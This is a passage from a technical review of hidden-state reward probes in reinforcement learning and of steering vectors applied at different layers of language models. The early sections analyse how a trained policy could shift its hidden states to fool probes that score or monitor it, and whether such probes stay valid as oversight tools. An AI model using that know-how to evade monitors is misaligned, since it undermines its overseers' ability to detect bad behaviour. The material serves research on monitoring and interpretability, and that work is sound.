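∇E[r_θ(y)] = E[r_θ(y) · ∇log π_θ(y)] + E[∇r_θ(y)]

The first term makes high-scoring responses more likely. The second raises the score of a response without changing its text, and it can do this only by changing the hidden states. A developer who backpropagates through the readout, as with an intermediate loss, trains on the second term directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term and treats the score as a fixed number.

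Leaving out the second term makes the problem less direct but does not remove it. The policy can still learn wordings that produce hidden states on which the probe is wrong. Every weight update also changes the hidden states. Training a policy to state a claim could strengthen its internal signs of confidence in that claim. A probe on the same policy would then give the claim a higher reward, which would reinforce it further.

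The systems differ in how exposed they are:

| System | Layers read | Model whose states are read | Use of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | All | Fixed model | Picks a finished answer |
| HSRM | Last | Fixed model | Picks a finished answer |
| POISE | 19 of 36 | Policy in training | Baseline |
| Features as Rewards | 20 and 30 of 48 | Frozen copy of the original model | Reward |
| R2M | Last | Policy in training | Part of the reward model |
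| APRM | Last, plus attention maps | Policy in training | Added to the advantage |

SWIFT and HSRM don't train the model that writes the answers, so its hidden states can't adapt to the readout. Both methods can still pick an answer that the readout scores too highly, and a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain one.

POISE reads the policy during training but gives it no incentive to deceive the probe. Because each baseline comes from an independent response, it has no effect on the expected gradient:

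E[b · ∇log π_θ(y)] = b · ∇Σ π_θ(y) = b · ∇1 = 0

A wrong baseline makes training noisier but doesn't change what the policy is trained to do, because the probabilities of all possible responses always add up to 1. A developer worried about evasion could therefore use hidden states for the baseline and take the reward from another source.

### Reading a frozen copy

Features as Rewards runs the policy's text through a frozen copy of the original model and computes the reward from probes on that copy's hidden states. The score r(y) therefore does not depend on θ, so the second term of the gradient is zero and the policy cannot raise its reward by changing its own hidden states. This also breaks the feedback loop between a claim and the policy's confidence in it.

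The reward now depends only on the text. The frozen copy and its probes act as a reward model that computes its score from layers 20 and 30, and a policy can exploit it like any other reward model, by finding text that scores too high. Requiring responses to be readable and specific rules out some exploits, and capping the probe's score at 0.95 removes the incentive to push it higher. A penalty also keeps the policy's token probabilities close to those of a reference model. But the researchers replaced the reference with the current policy every 192 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it changes overall.

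Prasad and colleagues also argue that small probes on existing features are safer than a fully fine-tuned reward model, because they have fewer ways to fit the labels and so should learn fewer spurious patterns. This is plausible, but a simple probe can still depend on a single misleading feature. For example, the early-layer truth probes that failed on negated statements were linear.

Even with a frozen copy, the probes may stop working as monitors of the policy itself, because training may change the policy's hidden states even though nothing rewards it for changing them. Prasad and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they used the reward probes to choose among 32 responses, reading either the frozen copy's states or the trained policy's own. The rates of successful corrections and retractions were almost the same with both, although this test used only one training run. Second,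 they ran the detection probes on the trained policy's states while it wrote. About 85 percent of the flagged claims were real hallucinations, and the probes caught 56 percent of all hallucinations.

The probes therefore remained useful after 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the behaviour was easier to learn than evasion, but they accept that more optimisation could change this. The second test is also easier to pass, because the reward never depended directly on the detection probes' scores.

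Another limit of a frozen copy is that it can't learn. If the policy becomes better than the original model at a task, the copy may no longer represent whether a response is right, and its scores become less reliable at the same time as the policy's text moves away from the probes' training data.

R2M and APRM avoid outdated readouts by reading the current policy and retraining as it changes. The retrained readouts are only as good as their training labels. APRM learns from solutions labelled by checking the final answer, and the same kind of check still supplies the usual part of its advantage. R2M forms its training pairs from the responses it scored highest and lowest, so if a bad type of response starts to get high scores, the next update can treat it as a good example.

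The results do not suggest that this happened on a large scale. With Llama 3 8B as the policy, R2M's reward model agreed with 78.6 percent of held-out preference labels after training, compared with 72.3 percent for the original reward model. AlpacaEval's judge, which had no access to hidden states, also preferred the policy's responses more often, even though they were shorter than those from ordinary RLOO. These tests show that the rewards and responses improved, but they don't measure whether a separate probe could still detect bad behaviour from the policy's hidden states, the part of the objection that matters most for oversight.

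## Steering at different depths

Developers can also add a steering vector to a model's hidden states while it runs, which changes its behaviour without training. The vector needs to be added at a layer followed by suitable computation, because the later layers can amplify the edit or undo it. This differs from reading hidden states, which requires a layer where the signal is easy to extract.

### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

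The most common recipe is contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Rimsky and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts from questions with two opposite answers. One question offers a quiz now for $1 or in a week for $2, and taking it now is the short-sighted answer. For each question i, the developer runs the model once with each answer and records the hidden state at the answer's letter. The steering vector for layer l is the average difference:

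v(l) = (1/N) Σ_i (h⁺_i(l) − h⁻_i(l))

Here h⁺ comes from the answer that shows the behaviour and h⁻ from the one that doesn't. The subtraction removes much of what is specific to each question. The effect of the answer letters also cancels if the short-sighted answer is A in half the questions and B in the other half.

To steer, the developer adds αv(l) to the hidden states at layer l. A negative α steers away from the behaviour. Each layer has its own vector, so moving an edit from layer 10 to layer 20 changes its direction as well as its location.

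### What the remaining layers do to an edit

After an edit at the last layer, only the output step remains:

logits = W · LN(h(L) + αv)

Without the normalisation, the edit would change the score of token i by α(w_i · v) for every prompt. Normalisation rescales the scores by a prompt-dependent amount, but the edit still pushes towards the same tokens.

Such an edit can't make a model choose short-sighted answers more often in a balanced multiple-choice test. If the model initially gives A and B equal probability on every question, raising the score of A by 1 relative to B gives the short-sighted answer a probability of 73 percent where it is A and 27 percent where it is B. The average stays at 50 percent. An edit can favour the short-sighted answer under either letter only if it comes early enough for later layers to combine it with the content of the question.

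A small edit at layer l changes the final hidden state at the same position by approximately

(I + J(L−1)) · … · (I + J(l)) · αv

This is the same product that carries the gradient down the stack during training. Multiplied out, it gives αv plus everything the later layers add in response. A later layer can double the effect by adding another αv or cancel it by adding −αv. Attention can also carry the edit to later positions, which is impossible for an edit made after the last layer.

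### Layer scans

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied CAA at every layer of four chat models for seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The first scan used α = −1 and α = +1 and measured the difference in the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour. Raj then tested strengths from −2 to 2 in the nine layers around the best one and selected the layer with the largest combined gain in both directions. Layer numbers start at 0:

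| Model | Selected layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11–13 of 32 | 0.35–0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12–16 of 32 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | 13–15 of 32 | 0.42–0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17–19 of 28 | 0.63–0.70 |

Only Qwen2.5's layers are clearly in the upper-intermediate range. The effects of steering were reliable within this test format. At the strengths Raj chose, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the data used for selection and 12.4 points on new data. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

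Steering had less predictable effects on free text. Steering toward hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. Raj had chosen steering strengths to limit the estimated loss on three general benchmarks to 3 points, but accuracy on GSM8K, which was not one of the three, fell by an average of 10 points.

### Hidden-state size as a confound

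Hidden states tend to grow with depth, so the same vector is a smaller relative change in a higher layer. A vector of length 10 is 20 percent of a hidden state of length 50 but only 5 percent of one of length 200. The vectors' own lengths also vary with depth. Raj therefore defines a relative strength

η = ‖αv(l)‖ / r(l)

where r(l) is the average length of an unsteered hidden state at layer l. The scans that selected the layers used raw values of α, so they compared layers at different relative strengths.

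In a separate test, Raj held η at 0.20 at seven depths between 0.25 and 0.75, steered one behaviour at a time and measured the change in the other six. The average change was about 3.6 points at a depth of 0.42 and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. This suggests that the advantage of middle layers isn't just due to hidden-state size. But the test measured side effects on other behaviours, pooled the four models and left out the top quarter of the network.

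The confound is even larger between models. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) found that typical hidden-state lengths differed by a factor of about 80 across four models of similar size. Knowing which α works in one model is therefore little help in choosing α for another.

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured steerability closer to the output. They used directions from sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states down into a large dictionary of features. For each feature related to refusal, they looked for the smallest tested coefficient that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. The table shows the share of features for which no coefficient up to 20 was enough:

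| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that missed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 20 | 77% | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22 | 85% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24 | 92% | No usable result |
| Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 48% | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36 | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 47% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 72% | 0% |

In both Gemma models, steering became harder in layers closer to the output. Khan and colleagues instead attribute the failure at layer 24 of the smaller model to the length of the hidden states, which was about 188 there compared with 75 at layer 22. This made each steering coefficient about 2.5 times as strong, and the model's text became incoherent before they could measure a normal response.

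In the 9B model, by contrast, the coefficients were too small for almost half of the features at layer 36. A fixed set of coefficients can make a late layer look unsteerable by steering too strongly or too weakly. The comparison also used different features at each layer, and the refusal detector, which searched for key phrases, missed about 42 percent of refusals in a check.

### Choosing a layer by separability

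Testing every layer at several strengths is expensive. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a cheaper rule that uses only the examples from which the developer builds the vector. They project each example's hidden state onto the steering direction and compute

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((s⁺² + s⁻²) / 2)

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups along that direction, and s⁺² and s⁻² are their variances. If the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.65, d′ is about 3.1. In effect, d′ measures how well the steering vector would work as a linear probe, so the rule tests directly whether reading predicts steering.

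The experiments steered Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B on five behaviours. A full search covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, or 110 runs per behaviour. Steering only at the layer with the highest d′ took 5 runs and recovered a median of 83 percent of the best layer's gain in multiple-choice tests. Trying the top three layers took 15 runs and recovered 97 percent.

Results varied by model and behavior. For hallucination in Gemma, steering at the top-ranked layer raised the share of intended answers from 32 to 72 percent, while steering at the best layer raised it to 96 percent. For sycophancy in Llama, steering at the top-ranked layer lowered this share from 86 to 82 percent. Each test set had only 50 questions, so differences of a few points may be noise.

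In free text, the result depended on the tokens used to build the vector:

| Hidden states used for the vector | Gain recovered, top layer | Gain recovered, top three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

A standard reward head also takes its input from the last token of a response. Here, the layer where that token best separated the two behaviours was often a poor place to steer.

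Hundia and colleagues don't compare d′ with a fixed rule such as always steering at the middle layer. That comparison matters because a fixed middle layer did as well as a learned score in the robot experiments. They also searched only to about 74 percent depth in Gemma, so their results don't show whether d′ would wrongly favour layers near the top.

### The Linear Accessibility Profile

The middle layer is a common default for steering, but it can fail completely. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, proposes the Linear Accessibility Profile, which records three quantities at each layer:

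- the accuracy of the logit lens, meaning how often its top token is the right one
- the probe gap, meaning how much the accuracy rises when a small trained network first corrects the hidden state
- the sensitivity of the output to small random changes at that layer.

The first is the main predictor of steering. Billa tested it on prompts with one-token answers, such as sums, capital cities and the next month in a sequence. The steering vector was the average hidden state for prompts with a chosen answer, such as "November", minus the average for the other prompts. Billa then measured how much adding this vector raised the probability of that answer elsewhere.

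In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the logit lens had an accuracy of zero up to layer 15 and became useful between layers 18 and 24. Steering at layer 13 had no effect in four of the five task groups and raised the target's probability by 0.6 points in the fifth. When Billa tried to turn answers about London into answers about Paris, steering at layer 13 didn't change the text, but steering at layer 22 made the model place Big Ben in Paris. In OLMo 2 1B, which has 16 layers, steering had no effect at layer 8 but worked at layer 13.

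The next table compares rules for choosing a layer in Gemma. The figures are increases in the target's probability, in percentage points:

| Task | Best layer | Highest lens accuracy, excluding the last layer | Always layer 24 | Best layer for a trained linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 35.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 0.4 |
| Changing word forms | 24.4 | 24.3 | 24.3 | – |
| Analogies | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | – |
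| Arithmetic | 13.0 | 13.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Geography | 8.4 | 8.4 | 6.6 | 3.4 |

The lens finds the best layer or one nearly as good in all five cases, but always using layer 24 does the same in three of them. The lens succeeds partly because both lens accuracy and steering effects increase with depth. Across all layers and tasks, the rank correlation between them was 0.78. A linear correlation controlling for depth was 0.51, so lens accuracy seems to add some information beyond depth.

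The linear probe was more than 93 percent accurate at every layer, yet steering in early layers had no effect. Billa concludes that the existence of a separating direction is not enough for steering to work. The accuracy figure is weak support for this because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, so a probe could be right 98 percent of the time by classifying every prompt as not having it.

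The nonlinear probe gives better evidence because it had to identify the right token out of about 256,000. It did so for 91 percent of sequences at layer 5, far below the layers where steering worked.

Billa explains the pattern with a linear approximation: steering should work if the output step turns the steering vector into a high score for the target token. The approximation is nearly exact at the top of the network, but lower down it leaves out everything the later layers add in response to the vector, so it can't explain why CAA works best near the middle of Llama and Mistral. In Billa's own refusal experiment, steering also had strong effects from the middle layer upwards in Llama 3.2 1B.

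The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Billa's vectors had to make one fixed token, such as "Paris", more likely, and a push towards that token works best in late layers, where few layers remain to change it. In the multiple-choice tests, the correct letter varied between questions, so later layers had to turn a general tendency into a specific answer.

### Edits that fade

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and rate after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on the model's hidden states for the story predicted these ratings well, and layer 9 of 32 was close to the best layer for predicting them. The researchers then used the probes' weights as steering vectors and followed the effect of steering through the network.

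Bigelow and colleagues found that adding the happiness vector at one layer didn't change the ratings. Probes detected the effect at the edited layer, but it vanished within a few layers. When they edited layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. They attribute the fading to self-repair, in which later layers correct for the intervention.

Active correction is one possible explanation. Another is that the added vector becomes relatively smaller as the hidden states grow. Higher layers may also represent happiness in a different direction, so their probes would not detect the vector even if it were still present. Editing eight layers can add a vector up to eight times as long as editing one layer does, so a single edit of the same total length would be a useful control.

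The type of vector also mattered. Vectors made from the difference between group averages worked at a single layer. A regression can give a large weight to a direction that helps with prediction even if hidden states hardly vary along it, and the model may make little use of that direction. A difference between averages follows how the hidden states differ between the two groups of texts.

In *First-Order Steering*, Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026) also found large differences in effect between vectors at the same depth. They chose one layer by a separability score similar to d′ and tried to induce three writing styles, alone and in combination. Ordinary CAA produced the intended style in 27 percent of cases. Vectors that approximated the effect of fine-tuning succeeded in 46 percent, but computing them requires fine-tuning the model first. They used a single layer because existing steering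 methods damage the output when applied at too many layers, which limits the use of multi-layer edits against fading.

### From the best layer for reading to the best layer for steering

The best layers for reading and steering can be close together. To steer hallucination in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, Raj selected layers 13, 13 and 18. Each is within about three layers of where Aiersilan's linear probes for false answers on TruthfulQA peaked. The steering layer and the probe peak both come later in Qwen, which suggests that they depend on some of the same processing. But three models are too few to establish a rule, and the two studies used different data.

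Nghiem and colleagues instead used steering to choose which layer to read. They picked the layer where directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking strongly changed a model's responses without making them incoherent. During fine-tuning, they tracked how far the hidden states at that layer moved along seven such directions. A monitor based on these movements identified models that had become broadly misaligned, with an AUROC of 0.989 on datasets left out of its calibration. A layer that is good for steering can therefore also be good for reading, but this result doesn't show that it was better than other layers.

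Probe accuracy is a less reliable guide to where steering works outside the layers around the peak. Many probes stay accurate up to the last layer, while CAA works mainly in a narrow band of layers. Bigelow and colleagues could read emotions well at layer 9 but couldn't steer there with the same probe's weights. It makes sense to use probe accuracy to shortlist a few layers, then test the steering vector at each one with strengths scaled to the size of the hidden states.

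All of these results could occur even if the last layer had lost no information about the prompt, because an edit there would still push towards the same tokens in every context. Early layers are clearer evidence that steering can fail for other reasons. Across all positions, they hold at least as much information as later layers, yet steering them often has no effect.
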